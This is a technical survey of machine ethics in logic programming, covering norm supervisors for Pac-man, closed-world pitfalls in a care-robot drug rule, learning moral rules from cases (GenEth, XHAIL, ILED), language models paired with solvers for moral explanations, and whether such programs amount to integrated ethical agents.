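The published run times come from small cases. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord simulated two trolley cases, one with a switch and one with a push, each with two people in danger and a third who might die to save them. Simulating each case with and without the action took between 0.591 and 1.116 seconds per simulation. Checking prohibitions and intentions took 0.57 seconds for both cases together, and testing whether the harm was a means took 0.49 seconds for the switch and 0.055 seconds for the push.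 In total, the two decisions took about 4.2 seconds, with fewer than 40 formulas in each case.

Hatschka and colleagues tested their weak constraints on the video game Pac-man, in which the player collects pellets in a maze and can sometimes eat the ghosts that chase him. A learning program chose the moves, and a supervisor filtered out those that broke a norm. They compared their supervisor with an earlier one by Emery Neufeld and colleagues, which used defeasible deontic logic. Both were evaluated over 1,000 games, and the times are averages, apparently per game.

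| Norm | Defeasible deontic logic | Weak constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Eat no ghosts | 10.1 s; 0.043 forbidden ghosts eaten per game | 6.7 s; 0.031 |
| Don't eat the blue ghost | 9.8 s; 0.01 | 6.5 s; 0.001 |

Under the second norm, the learning program won 94 per cent of its games with the earlier supervisor and 91 per cent with the new one. Hatschka and colleagues suggest that their version avoids eating a forbidden ghost even when that means losing the game. They also tried a more complicated set of norms, in which Pac-man must stop for one move after eating any ghost and may eat orange ghosts once he has eaten one. The average time was again 6.7 seconds.

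A game consists of many moves, so each decision probably took a small fraction of a second. But Pac-man has only five options at any moment, and the supervisor looks just far enough ahead to see whether he might eat a ghost. Hatschka and colleagues also had to translate "don't eat the ghost" into bans on particular moves for each position of a nearby ghost. They note that even simple obligations required many weak constraints, and that a duty such as keeping a child dry would be harder to encode, because the agent must also prevent other things from making the child wet. The averages don't show how long the slowest decision took, which matters most to an agent with a deadline.

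## Where the facts, values and exceptions come from

Ann drives her neighbour to the clinic because a programmer entered the emergency as a fact, wrote a rule that an emergency excuses her, and ranked travel time above a missed meeting. The solver works out what follows from these inputs but produces none of them, and it would process a false fact or an unfair ranking the same way. Every moral program needs a description of the situation, a ranking of values and a list of exceptions. Programmers usually write all three by hand, as Ganascia did when he added the preference for lying over murder. That is manageable for a famous case with two options, but an agent that faces new cases every day needs another source. Researchers have tried learning the rules from cases that people have judged, and using a language model to write the facts and rules.

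### When a missing fact counts as safety

Negation as failure makes the description of the situation especially important, because a fact that nobody entered counts as false. Suppose a robot in a care home may hand out a painkiller when a patient asks for one, unless it would do harm:

```
give ← requested, not harm.
harm ← allergic.
```

If the patient's record doesn't mention allergies, the program can't derive `harm`, so the robot gives the drug. The program treats "no harm can be derived" as "no harm will occur", which logicians call the closed-world assumption. This assumption works for a complete timetable, but a medical record may not mention allergies either because the patient has none or because nobody asked.

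Classical negation separates these possibilities. The programmer keeps the rule about allergies and replaces the first line:

```
give ← requested, ¬harm.
¬harm ← ¬allergic.
ask ← requested, not harm, not ¬harm.
```

The robot now gives the drug only if the record states that the patient isn't allergic. The last line covers the case where harm is unknown because the program can derive neither harm nor its absence.

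| Patient's record | With `not harm` | With `¬harm` | With `¬harm` and the rule for asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allergic | withhold | withhold | withhold |
| Not allergic | give | give | give |
| No entry | give | withhold | ask |

Caution has drawbacks, though. Suppose 1,000 patients ask for the drug, 200 of their records have no entry, and two of those 200 patients are allergic. The first program gives the drug to both. The second protects them but leaves the other 198 in pain unnecessarily. The third requires 200 questions, and someone who knows the answers has to be there.

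The more possible harms the program must rule out, the more likely it is that a patient's record lacks a needed entry. If it must rule out ten, and each entry is missing from 5 per cent of records independently of the others, about 40 per cent of records will have at least one gap. Waiting can also harm a patient, so if the programmer counts untreated pain as harm and requires proof that every option is harmless, including doing nothing, a missing entry may leave the robot with no permitted option.

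Atf (2025), in *Rule-Based Moral Principles for Explaining Uncertainty in Natural Language Generation*, proposes Prolog rules for handling uncertainty in the output of language models. Each uncertainty tag (low, medium or high) triggers a response based on principles such as precaution or deference, and a plain-language reason for it. The rules make the policy on uncertainty visible, but they can't correct a wrong tag.

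A programmer can also reintroduce the closed-world assumption by accident. If the cautious program includes the line `¬allergic ← not allergic`, it concludes that a patient is not allergic whenever the record has no entry about the allergy, and it then gives the drug to all 200 such patients.

### Learning a principle from ethicists' verdicts

Inductive logic programming learns rules from verdicts. Given background facts, positive examples and negative examples, it searches for a rule that, together with the background facts, implies all the positive examples and none of the negative ones.

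*GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) used this method to learn when one action is morally preferable to another. In its main example, a car must either take control from its driver or leave the driver in charge. For each action, an ethicist enters a whole number for every duty, positive if the action satisfies the duty and negative if it violates it. GenEth then subtracts the numbers for the worse action from those for the better one. The table gives the differences for all six training cases.

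| Case | Better action | Avoid collision | Stay in lane | Respect driver's autonomy | Keep to speed limit | Prevent imminent harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Driver moves into a clear lane to avoid an object | leave | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2. Driver keeps drifting out of lane | take control | 0 | 2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3. Driver speeds to a hospital with a passenger | leave | 0 | 0 | 2 | −2 | 2 |
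| 4. Driver brakes for a hay bale with a vehicle close behind | take control | 1 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 4 |
| 5. Driver speeds badly for no apparent reason | take control | 0 | 0 | −2 | 4 | 0 |
| 6. Driver hasn't braked for a person ahead | take control | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 2 |

Reversing the signs in each row gives a negative example. GenEth begins with a principle so general that it prefers every action to every other. It raises the minimum difference required for each duty until the principle covers no negative example, and adds an alternative condition whenever this would lose a positive one. After six cases, one action is preferable to another if the differences between them satisfy at least one of these lines:

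```
lane ≥ 1
collision ≥ 1
harm ≥ 1
speed ≥ 1 and harm ≥ −1
lane ≥ −1 and autonomy ≥ −1 and speed ≥ −1 and harm ≥ −1
```

Here `harm` stands for the duty to prevent harm, so a higher number is better. The fourth line contains a learned exception. The car should stop a driver from speeding unless doing so would be clearly worse at preventing harm, as on the trip to the hospital.

The principle fits all six training cases, but a seventh that it can't handle is easy to find. Suppose a driver swerves out of the lane to avoid a child, and taking control would steer the car back towards the child. Taking control scores 2 higher on staying in lane and 4 lower on preventing harm. Taking control is therefore preferable under the first line of the principle, but leaving the driver in charge is preferable under the third, so the principle ranks each action above the other. These two duties don't conflict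 in any of the training cases. In the first case the driver also leaves the lane, but the car would have left it under automated control too.

Anderson and Anderson acknowledge that six cases don't cover everything a car might encounter, and they expect further cases to refine the principle. GenEth helps by detecting contradictions. If two cases have the same numbers but opposite verdicts, the ethicist must add a morally relevant feature that distinguishes them or use a wider range of numbers. But GenEth can't detect a conflict involving a case that nobody has entered, so someone still has to think of that case.

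Five ethicists answered 28 multiple-choice dilemmas so that their answers could be compared with GenEth's. The dilemmas concerned reminding patients to take medication, responding when patients refuse treatment, search and rescue, and driving. The ethicists' answers matched GenEth's in 123 of 140 instances, or 88 per cent, and the majority agreed with it on every dilemma. One of the ethicists had also worked on the project and agreed with the program every time. Without that person, the figure is 95 of 112, or 85 per cent. About 60 per cent of the questions were also training cases, including six of the eight about driving. Agreement on a training case mainly shows that the other ethicists share the trainer's opinion. Only about 11 questions tested whether the learned principles extend to new cases.

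A learned exception is only as reliable as the verdicts it was learned from. Suppose the ethicist had judged the third case the other way, wanting the car to stop the driver on the way to the hospital. The fourth line could then shrink to `speed ≥ 1`, and the third would need the extra condition `speed ≥ −1`. The new principle would have no hospital exception, yet it would fit the changed cases perfectly. Consistency with the training cases therefore can't show which of the two principles is right.

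The numbers also depend on judgements. In the third case, the car knows only that the driver has set the navigation system to a hospital. The ethicist treats this as a sign that speeding may prevent harm, but a driver late for visiting hours would have entered the same destination. Anderson and Anderson leave other parts of a system to determine the current values of such features and their probabilities.

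### From a company's code to rules for its staff

Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi, in *Learning Answer Set Programming Rules For Ethical Machines*, doubt that anyone can grade duties from −2 to 2, so they learn rules from facts about each case instead. They study customer service, where company codes demand confidentiality, accuracy and accountability. These terms are open-textured, meaning that no definition settles in advance which new cases they cover. For instance, a code may require staff to write professionally without stating what counts as unprofessional in a particular reply.

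In their first example, a customer asks about a product and the employee replies that it is environmentally friendly, although this has nothing to do with the question. The trainer labels the reply unethical. Two more replies, which have only placeholder names, get the same label, and another two count as acceptable. A learning system called XHAIL first abduces the conclusions it needs, here that three particular replies are unethical. It then collects the facts that hold of each one, replaces the names with a variable and deletes any conditions it can do without. The result was:

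```
unethical(V) ← sensitiveSlogan(V), not_relevant(V), answer(V).
```

This rule is more specific than "be honest", and an employee could understand it. But the examples as printed don't require both conditions. All three unethical replies are irrelevant and contain a sensitive slogan, while the two acceptable ones are relevant and contain none. Either condition alone would classify all five correctly, and XHAIL is supposed to choose shorter rules over longer ones. The difference matters when a customer asks about a product's environmental record, because a rule that mentioned only slogans would classify the employee's answer as unethical. To justify the longer rule, the trainer would have to include one acceptable reply that is relevant and contains a slogan, and another that is irrelevant and contains none.

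The background knowledge also includes a closed-world rule, under which a reply counts as irrelevant unless the program can derive that it is relevant. If the trainer forgets to mark a slogan as relevant, the program treats it as irrelevant and classifies the employee who used it as unethical.

With two more cases added, XHAIL learned a rule against running down a competitor, even truthfully, and a rule about confidentiality:

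```
unethical(tell(V2, infoabout(V2))) ←
    not_authorized(tell(V1, infoabout(V2))), client(V1), client(V2).
```

As printed, this rule makes it unethical to give the second client information about himself whenever the first client isn't authorised to have it. The head should presumably contain `tell(V1, infoabout(V2))`. An advantage of learning explicit rules is that a reader can find such a mistake much more easily than in the weights of a neural network.

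XHAIL has to relearn its rules from all the examples whenever a new one is added. *Towards Ethical Machines Via Logic Programming* (Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi, 2019) therefore uses ILED, which revises its rules one example at a time. The first example was a reply that marketed a product as a healthy way to lose weight, without supporting evidence. From it, ILED learned the rule that every answer is unethical. The second was an acceptable reply with supporting evidence, so ILED narrowed the rule to answers without such evidence. After four examples, ILED had also learned a rule against spreading false beliefs.

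The fourth example shows how much the learned rule depends on the trainer. The reply exploits the customer's emotions but spreads no false belief, and the trainer labels it acceptable, so the new rule doesn't mention emotions. Yet Dyoub and colleagues write that evoking fear or sadness to manipulate customers is unethical. A trainer who applied that principle to the reply would have taught the program a different rule.

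Learning also replaces some open-textured terms with others. The program no longer has to interpret "honesty", but somebody must decide whether a slogan is sensitive, whether it is relevant and whether a reply exploits emotions. For these rules, the trainer supplies the answers with each example. Neither paper tests the rules on new conversations. The first reports only run times, 1.67 seconds for the slogan rule and 9.39 seconds for all three cases together, and the second describes a preliminary experiment without giving an accuracy. Both leave a trial in a real chat to future work.

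### Language models that supply the missing premises

A language model can write facts about a new situation without a trainer. One of the first systems to combine this with a solver for moral explanations was Logic-Explainer, which Quan, Valentino and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Ethical Explanations of Large Language Models through Iterative Symbolic Refinement*, built around GPT-3.5-turbo. It has to explain why a statement such as "I crushed the frog" describes something wrong, in five steps:

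1. The model writes some premises and guesses which moral norm the act violates, such as the norm of care.
2. The model translates the premises into Prolog rules.
3. A solver tries to prove a violation, using general rules such as "physical harm to an animal violates the norm of care".
4. If the solver proves the violation that the model guessed, the explanation counts as valid and the loop ends.
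5. Otherwise, the system keeps only the premises that the proof used, asks the model for the missing ones and has it guess again.

The fifth step is a kind of abduction, but a much looser one than in logic programs. There, abduction chooses from a fixed list of abducibles and must respect integrity constraints. Here, the language model can propose any premise that seems to complete the argument. It can invent an emergency as easily as Ann's program, which went wrong when the programmer let it assume one.

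For the frog, the model generates the statements that crushing is compression and that compression is a pushing force. No premise connects a pushing force with physical harm, so the solver compares the two phrases numerically and accepts them as similar enough, with a score of 0.823. This lets the system handle different wording, but it could also lead the system to classify a harmless act as wrong. If the model generated the statement that gently pushing a dog through a door involves a pushing force, the solver could again conclude that an animal had suffered physical harm.

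Quan and colleagues tested the system on 166 easy and 145 hard statements and compared it with chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model reasons step by step without a solver. The F1 score in the table accounts for both missing the violated norm and naming the wrong one.

| Method | Valid explanations, easy | Valid explanations, hard | F1, easy | F1, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought | 22.9% | 10.3% | 54.5 | 54.1 |
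| Logic-Explainer, before refinement | 40.4% | 31.7% | 52.8 | 58.3 |
| Logic-Explainer, after three rounds | 65.1% | 55.2% | 57.6 | 58.6 |
| Humans | not applicable | not applicable | 85.1 | 83.4 |

Three rounds of refinement raised the share of valid explanations by about 24 percentage points on both the easy and the hard statements. The F1 score rose by only 4.8 points on the easy statements and 0.3 on the hard ones, and stayed far below the human level. Validity can rise more than the F1 score because an explanation counts as valid if the solver and the model arrive at the same norm, even if that norm is wrong. In a sample of invalid explanations that people examined, about 82 per cent lacked a plausible premise and the rest contained no discernible argument.

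One of Logic-Explainer's published examples is the statement "I left from the prison without checking out". The first explanation fails because no premise classifies this as disobedience. After one round, the model has added that leaving without permission breaks prison rules and disobeys the guards, and the solver finds a proof. A second round only removes premises that the proof didn't need. But the speaker could be an escaped prisoner or a visitor who forgot to sign out, and the same proof applies to both despite their different positions. Logic-Explainer's rules also have no exceptions, so adding a fact about the speaker can't cancel a violation that has already been derived.

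### A valid proof from a wrong translation

Later work gave the loop stronger logics. Farjami, Redondi and Valentino (2026), in *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI*, used 103 cases, 47 from bioethics and similar reasoning and the rest from general reasoning. Two language models, GPT-4o and an early DeepSeek model, translated each case into one of four logics, and a theorem prover checked the result. The models could revise their explanations up to three times. GPT-4o with KD, the standard deontic logic, performed best, producing a valid explanation in 80 of the 103 cases. None of the four logics was non-monotonic, although the cases included default reasoning.

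In one case, a patient severely confused by a fever refuses a simple, life-saving treatment. The explanation that he ought to receive it failed the first check in all four logics, and GPT-4o repaired it differently each time. For first-order logic, it added an exception to the rule about respecting refusals, for patients who lack mental competence. For one of the deontic logics, it added that the duty to promote wellbeing takes precedence when a refusal isn't autonomous. That is a ranking of values, which the model supplied because the proof needed one. Most people would probably accept the ranking here, but the prover would also accept an objectionable one, because it checks only the syntax, the consistency of the premises and whether the conclusion follows.

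A derivation is valid if the conclusion follows from the formal rules and facts, and a translation is correct if those rules and facts mean what the original text means. A solver can check only the first. Suppose a company tells its staff not to disclose personal data unless the customer has agreed, and a language model offers two translations:

```
forbidden ← personal_data, not agreed.
forbidden ← personal_data, refused.
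```

Both translations permit disclosure if the customer agreed and forbid it if the customer refused, so both would pass a test with only those two cases. If nobody asked the customer, the first forbids disclosure but the second permits it. Every derivation is valid under either translation, but only the first matches the instruction.

The facts can also be wrong. Suppose a program contains the rule `respect_refusal ← refused, not confused`, and the model summarises the patient's story without mentioning his confusion. Negation as failure treats the missing fact as false, so the program derives `respect_refusal` and he goes untreated.

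De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, report how such translations fail in practice. They used a language model to extract 185 moral dilemmas from novels by Hugo, Austen, Melville and Dostoevsky and to encode each one as a premise and two duties. A solver then checked that the character could fulfil either duty but not both, and 156 of the dilemmas passed. For another batch, which a model invented, they give the reasons for failure:

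| Result | Dilemmas (of 130) |
|---|---|
| The duties exclude each other, as intended | 101 |
| The character could fulfil both duties | 20 |
| One duty was impossible to begin with | 8 |
| The solver couldn't read the encoding | 1 |

The check removes false dilemmas of this kind, but an encoding can pass it without being faithful to the story. In *Les Misérables*, Jean Valjean steals bread for his sister's hungry children. If the model wrote that he could only steal or let them starve, the two duties would exclude each other and the dilemma would pass the check, even if a reader of the novel could think of a third option. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues note that the solver examines only the encoding, not the narrative. Their encoding also can't express that one duty outweighs the other.

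Some of these errors occur because models are weak at writing formal languages, and such errors are becoming less common. Ishay and Lee (2026), in *LLMs as ASP Programmers*, had five language models write answer set programs and revise them after seeing the solver's output. On a test of default reasoning, average accuracy rose from 59.0 to 90.5 per cent for sceptical questions, which ask what holds in every answer set, and from 52.9 to 81.0 per cent for credulous questions. On another test, in which the text states which rule takes priority, average accuracy fell from 84.7 to 82.4 per cent. The models may already do well on that test because they can follow the stated order without a solver.

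These problems have known answers and mostly state their rules outright, which moral texts seldom do. The model also determines when its program is finished, so a program that runs without errors but misrepresents the problem can pass. *DeonticBench* (2026), a set of problems about applying rules, includes a reference Prolog program for every problem, so one can compare the translation as well as the final answer. For a disputed moral principle, however, people would first have to agree on the reference.

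### How language models treat moral exceptions

A language model that writes exceptions should change its verdict when a morally relevant fact appears and keep it when an irrelevant one does. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) tested the first requirement by adding context to scenarios in which a person could follow or break a moral rule. Nearly all the models became more likely to favor breaking the rule, most of them by 5 to 15 percentage points. Information about consequences had the largest average effect, followed by emotional and then relational details. Some of the added facts may justify breaking the rule, so this sensitivity isn't an error in itself.

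Irrelevant facts also change verdicts. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), four models judged who was at fault in everyday conflicts. Verdicts changed in 12.1 per cent of cases when the narrator admitted to having reacted this way before, and in 8.1 per cent when the account included an irrelevant detail, such as unusually warm weather. Some of these changes may be ordinary variation between runs, but the small gap between the two rates suggests that a changed verdict is weak evidence that the model has identified an exception. A default rule with a stated exception for repeated behaviour would give the same verdict whatever the weather.

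Finding out which exceptions people accept requires asking them. In *Morality is Contextual*, Morlat, Nahon and colleagues (2025) collected judgements from 101 participants on 300 scenarios involving killing, deceiving or breaking the law. Participants could blame the person, support them or remain neutral. A system that learned from these answers how context changes the verdict scored about 60 per cent for agreement with majority judgements, roughly double the score of a language model prompted directly. Like GenEth, the system gets its exceptions from the people who judged the cases, but it drew on many more people.

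Training a model to argue well about moral conflicts doesn't necessarily improve its judgement either. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues trained a small language model on the 156 dilemmas from novels, rewarding the arguments the model itself preferred. Afterwards, reversing the order of the options changed its verdict in 6.6 per cent of ambiguous cases, down from 14.3 per cent. But it identified the correct moral of a fable in only 53.4 per cent of cases, down from 56.5 per cent, and it more often accepted the user's description of a conflict without question. They ran each version of the training only once, so the exact figures are uncertain, but in all three versions consistency improved and judgement didn't.

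## The argument that these systems are not yet integrated agents

When the program for the care-home robot derives `give`, no patient has received a painkiller yet. Some other part of the robot has to hear the request, read the record, hand over the tablet and check later whether it helped. In an integrated agent architecture, perception, belief, goals, moral evaluation, choice and action run together in one system. One can argue that the programs of Ganascia and of Pereira and Saptawijaya fall short of this:

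1. An ethical agent must assess its situation, hold goals, evaluate actions morally, reconcile several principles, act, and revise its decisions when the world changes.
2. These programs supply mainly the moral evaluation.
3. The missing parts affect the verdict, so they are not routine engineering.
4. The programs are therefore not yet integrated ethical agents.

This argument is a reconstruction. *Ethical Judgment of Agents' Behaviors in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier, 2016) makes claims that support the second premise. *Dealing with ethical conflicts in autonomous agents and multi-agent systems* (Belloni, Berger and colleagues, 2015) explains why assessing a situation is difficult. Neither paper gives the full list of requirements, the third premise or the conclusion in this form.

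### What an ethical agent has to do

Belloni and colleagues describe a medical monitoring system that detects risky behaviour in a patient, who tells it that he doesn't want his privacy invaded. To decide whether to warn his doctor, the system must recognise the behaviour as risky, have the patient's health as a goal, evaluate both warning the doctor and staying silent, and weigh health against privacy. It must then send the message or withhold it, and reconsider if the patient later collapses.

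Most of these requirements follow from ordinary definitions of an agent. Boissier and colleagues quote Franklin and Graesser, who define an autonomous agent as a system that senses its environment and acts on it over time, pursuing its own agenda and affecting what it will sense later. A logic program that receives its facts from a programmer, prints an answer set and stops doesn't meet this definition.

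The requirement to reconcile several principles is easier to dispute. A strict utilitarian follows only one, yet few people would deny that he is an ethical agent. Cointe and colleagues give a practical reason for including several, which is that when one principle can't rank two options, the agent can turn to another.

An agent's goals matter because they can conflict with its moral duties. Boissier and colleagues point out that people build artificial agents to do a job for a user or operator, and that the usual designs have no explicit way to arbitrate between ethical principles and the agent's interests. Hank, the agent in the trolley program, has no such job, so the program never has to weigh a duty against a task.

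### Logic-based ethics and cognitive architectures

Cointe and colleagues sort earlier work into four approaches:

| Approach | How it works | Limitation they see |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics by design | Designers analyse every situation in advance and program a safe response | No explicit ethical concepts |
| Casuistry | A program learns rules from experts' judgements of cases | Experts must describe many cases, and good behaviour is still not guaranteed |
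| Logic-based ethics | Programmers translate a known ethical principle into a logic program | The program judges an option by only one principle |
| Cognitive architectures | Designers represent beliefs, desires, intentions and sometimes emotions explicitly | The agent doesn't reason about other agents' ethics |

Under logic-based ethics, they cite two papers by Ganascia from 2007 and one by Saptawijaya and Pereira from 2014. They say that such programs formalise a theory of the right, which determines the right action given certain values. The theory of the good, which determines what is valuable or bad, is commonly a parameter that somebody else fills in. Ganascia's Aristotelian program fits this description. Its rules for `just` and `unjust` stay the same whether the programmer adds `better(lie, murder)` or `better(murder, lie)`, but the speaker lies under the first and tells the truth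 under the second.

A logic-based program can take its values from outside and still apply several principles, so Cointe and colleagues are wrong to infer that such programs can judge an option by only one. The 2026 program by Icard and colleagues for Sartre's *The Wall* applies five moral rules to the same two lies, although the programmers supply the utilities. However, it produces five separate verdicts and has no rule for combining them. The programmers also supply Pablo's beliefs. Ten years after the classification, a program from Ganascia's own group therefore still left people to assess the situation and reconcile the principles.

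The classification only partly supports the second premise. By separating the logic programs from cognitive architectures, it implies that they lack a full representation of an agent's beliefs, desires and intentions. But Cointe and colleagues present all four approaches as ways of designing autonomous agents, and never say that the logic programs are not agents. Their main criticism is that none of the four lets an agent represent and judge the ethics of others. Logic also appears on both sides of the division, since one of their examples of a cognitive architecture is work by Bringsjord and others on deontic logic for robots. In the demonstration of their own model, the programmers again enter the beliefs by hand.

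The code itself is better evidence for the second premise:

| Requirement | Ganascia's 2007 programs | Trolley programs in Acorda |
|---|---|---|
| Assess the situation | The programmer enters the facts | The programmer enters the facts |
| Hold goals | The speaker must answer | Every solution must reach an ending |
| Evaluate actions morally | Yes | Yes |
| Reconcile several principles | A separate program for each theory | A prohibition, then a count of deaths |
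| Act | Prints an answer | Prints an action |
| Revise | The programmer changes the facts and runs it again | The programmer changes the facts and runs it again |

### Situation assessment as part of the ethical problem

Belloni and colleagues wrote for ETHICAA, a research project on ethics and autonomous agents whose members included Ganascia, Bonnet and Boissier. They argue that ethical principles are hard to put into practice partly because machines have a limited ability to assess situations. International humanitarian law, for example, requires soldiers to distinguish combatants from civilians. A programmer can write this rule in one line, but a machine can hardly apply it because many of the features that mark someone as a combatant depend on context.

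Another of their examples is a self-driving car that may have to break the highway code in an emergency. Ann's program had a similar exception for promises, which worked because the programmer entered `emergency` as a fact. The car has to determine for itself whether there is an emergency, and its model of the road may be incomplete.

Belloni and colleagues also find that work on ethical reasoning tends to use a single paradigm, such as norms, rights or consequences. They want a framework with several ethical principles, and they include models for situation assessment in the ethical reasoning itself. They suggest that an agent facing a conflict could delay the decision, hand it to somebody else, give up a goal, or look for new data that might change the conflict, which is why it needs more than a single evaluation. Ian's program can't do any of these, because its only options are to shove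 or to watch.

### The agent cycle behind the trolley programs

Pereira and Saptawijaya have a reply to the second premise, because they took their trolley programs to be part of a larger agent design. Pereira and Lopes, in *Prospective Logic Agents*, set out the design as a repeating cycle:

1. The agent derives its active goals from its knowledge base. If it can't satisfy them all, it also considers scenarios that satisfy only some.
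2. It reasons backwards from the goals to the abducibles that could achieve them. Integrity constraints and preferences remove some combinations.
3. It reasons forwards from each remaining combination to the consequences.
4. It compares the resulting scenarios, for example by weighing the utility of each consequence by its probability. Moral rules can also apply here.
5. If it needs more information to choose, it consults an "oracle", which may be a sensor, another agent or some other outside system. It then runs through the reasoning again.
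6. It commits to the chosen abducibles, updates its knowledge base and starts over.

Their example begins with a tornado forecast, which allows the agent to assume that a tornado will come. A constraint discards any scenario in which the agent makes this assumption but does not deal with the emergency. This leaves one scenario with no tornado and another in which the agent decides to board up the house. If it chooses the second and has no boards at home, another constraint makes it buy some. The prediction thus gives the agent a new task, buying boards, that nobody entered as a goal.

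Pereira and Lopes had a working implementation in Acorda, which they had already used to model diagnosis problems, but they thought it too early to give a complete formal semantics for the combined system. They also left the moral theory outside the scope of their paper, although their diagram of the cycle includes it. They describe this theory as a set of precepts that the agent must obey regardless of calculated utility.

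The trolley programs supply that moral theory but use only part of the cycle. They generate the possible actions, derive their consequences, apply the constraints and compare the remaining actions. As printed, they contain no sensor, no oracle and no update after the choice. In Hank's program, `save_men` is only a label on one of the outcomes, and the goal of saving the five isn't derived from anything Hank wants.

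In the 2014 paper, Saptawijaya and Pereira describe a life cycle in which an agent observes, thinks, decides and acts. By then they had built new components for abduction and for updating but had not yet joined them, which was the next step. To make an agent react to events, they sketched a rule that adds a trigger when some condition holds, and a constraint that discards every solution without the required response. For example, smoke in a building could trigger an evacuation. They had not yet chosen a formalism for arguing about reasons or for recognising other people's intentions.

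The system closest to a complete agent was an earlier prototype of the princess story, which ran in Acorda with a graphical display. The robot generated three scenarios (crossing either of two guarded bridges, or not crossing the river), predicted their consequences and chose among them. It could also adopt new moral rules during the story. But it operated in a small virtual world whose designers had decided in advance what it could encounter.

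Saptawijaya's later thesis, *Machine ethics via logic programming*, combines abduction and updating in a system called Qualm. Saptawijaya and Pereira explain that the programmer must supply all the rules at the start, which limits updating for an agent in a changing world. The princess, for example, can impose a new rule on the robot only if somebody has already written it.

The second premise is therefore fair to the trolley programs but too harsh on the research programme as a whole. Boissier and colleagues listed the 2014 paper among attempts to build artificial agents that behave acceptably. Bonnet and Boissier were main authors of that report, and a year later they and Cointe classified the same paper as logic-based ethics. Larroque (2014), in *Simulation des raisonnements éthiques par logiques non-monotones*, similarly compares prospective logic to a BDI agent that follows norms. He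 adds that in non-monotonic models of ethics generally, the designer still has to provide the intentions, causal rules and common sense.

### Does Acorda use only one principle?

The trolley programs combine a prohibition on intentional killing with a comparison of deaths. If these are two separate principles, the charge that logic-based programs use a single principle is false. But Cointe and colleagues count the doctrine of double effect, which contains both, as one principle. By that count, the charge is correct but much weaker, since a single principle can take account of both duties and consequences.

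There is a more serious gap in the loop case, where the doctrines of double and triple effect give different answers about whether Ned may divert the trolley. The programmer decides between them by choosing a definition of `intentional_killing`. Pereira and Saptawijaya left rules for resolving conflicts between moral rules for future work. An agent that held both doctrines would need such a rule before it could act.

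### Ganascia's aim

Ganascia's 2007 programs are not integrated agents, but this is hardly an objection to them. He wanted to compare ethical theories, and a program can do that without perceiving or acting. Larroque called this work the most complete study so far because it modelled three ethical systems, when most studies covered one or two. Boissier and colleagues, including Ganascia, left the 2007 work off their list of attempts to build agents, but they included a later architecture by Tufis and Ganascia for BDI agents that follow norms.

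The argument applies only if someone wants to use the programs inside a working system. Ganascia did hope that defaults would help design discreet software assistants. Such an assistant would have to work out who is asking, what they already know and what they would do with the answer. In the program modelled on Constant, the programmer supplies the consequences of each answer, so the program doesn't have to do the hardest part of being discreet.

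### Changing only the facts

The third premise is the easiest to test, because one can change the description of a situation without changing any moral rule. In the footbridge program, Ian stands next to something heavy. The table compares what is really there with the facts the program receives, and follows the printed rules for double effect.

| What is really there | Facts entered | Verdict | Result |
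|---|---|---|---|
| A heavy man | heavy, human | watch | Five people die |
| A heavy rock | heavy, inanimate | shove | Nobody dies |
| A heavy man | heavy, inanimate | shove | Ian kills the man |
| A heavy rock | heavy, human | watch | Five people die needlessly |
| A heavy rock | heavy | watch | Five people die needlessly |

In the third row, one wrong fact makes the program recommend what its moral rule forbids. It derives `kill(0)`, so the ending doesn't count as an intentional killing, and then prefers no deaths to five. In the last row, nobody has classified the object, so the program derives no ending for the shove and discards it.

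Suppose the side track in the bystander program is empty, so Hank can save everyone by throwing the switch. If we delete the facts about John to model this case and run the printed rules, Hank watches the five die. The rule for a successful rescue requires some `kill(N)`, which the program can't derive with nobody on the side track. The rescue therefore has no ending, and the first constraint discards it. The programmers didn't need a rule for an empty track because the case they were modelling always had a man on it.

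The repair takes two lines:

```
occupied <- human(X), on_side(X).
kill(0) <- turn_side, not occupied.
```

Hank now throws the switch when the track is empty, but also when the sensors have missed a crowd standing on it. As soon as somebody connects the program to sensors, the programmer has to decide which mistake is worse, as with the missing allergy entries.

These tests establish that the facts affect the verdict, but the missing parts could still be routine engineering. A payroll program also gives the wrong answer if someone enters the wrong hours, and this doesn't reveal a deep problem about wages. Telling a man from a rock is an ordinary task for a vision system, even when a mistake would have serious consequences. The third premise is stronger for facts such as "combatant", "emergency" or "doesn't deserve the truth", because deciding whether these apply takes much of the judgement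 that the moral rule was supposed to provide.

The premise also holds for deciding how carefully to look. In the cycle that Pereira and Saptawijaya describe, the agent may consult an oracle when it needs more information to choose between scenarios. If the facts wrongly describe the man beside Ian as inanimate, shoving him is clearly the best scenario, and the agent has no reason to check. A person in poor light would look again before pushing, because the act would be terrible if the object turned out to be a man. An agent can do the same only if its moral evaluation can trigger another look before it settles on an action, which isn't possible in a program that only receives finished facts.

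## Attempts to build the reasoning into a working agent

Several groups have connected moral rules to other parts of an agent, such as desires, sensors or a learned skill. Some of these systems are still logic programs that assess one invented story. Others trade shares, play a video game or drive a simulated taxi while norms restrict what they do.

### Four linked models

Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2017), in *A Declarative Modular Framework for Representing and Applying Ethical Principles*, developed their causal trolley program into a general framework for assessing actions. They wanted to move the burden of moral reasoning from the programmer to the program. The framework consists of four models in answer set programming:

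- The action model takes the actions somebody performs and works out which events follow.
- The causal model traces which events are consequences of which action.
- The model of the Good gives each event a positive or negative weight.
- The model of the Right uses the causes and weights to label each action permissible or impermissible.

The action and causal models contain no ethics, so a programmer can change the moral theory without changing the description of the world. The weight of an event depends on how many people it affects, how much each group counts, and how important the value or right at stake is.

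In the test case, a doctor has three experimental treatments for a disease that is very hard to live with. The program simulates giving each treatment to 100 patients.

| Treatment | Cured | Killed | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | 15 | 20 | 65 |
| Beta | 30 | 25 | 45 |
| Gamma | 50 | 30 | 20 |

With treatment Gamma, 30 of the 50 cured patients survive only because they receive organs from the 30 who die. Berreby and colleagues applied eight principles to the treatments, under two theories of the Good. If the Good is helpfulness, each cure counts +1, each death −1 and each unchanged patient 0. If it is respect for the right to life, each patient the treatment doesn't kill counts +1.

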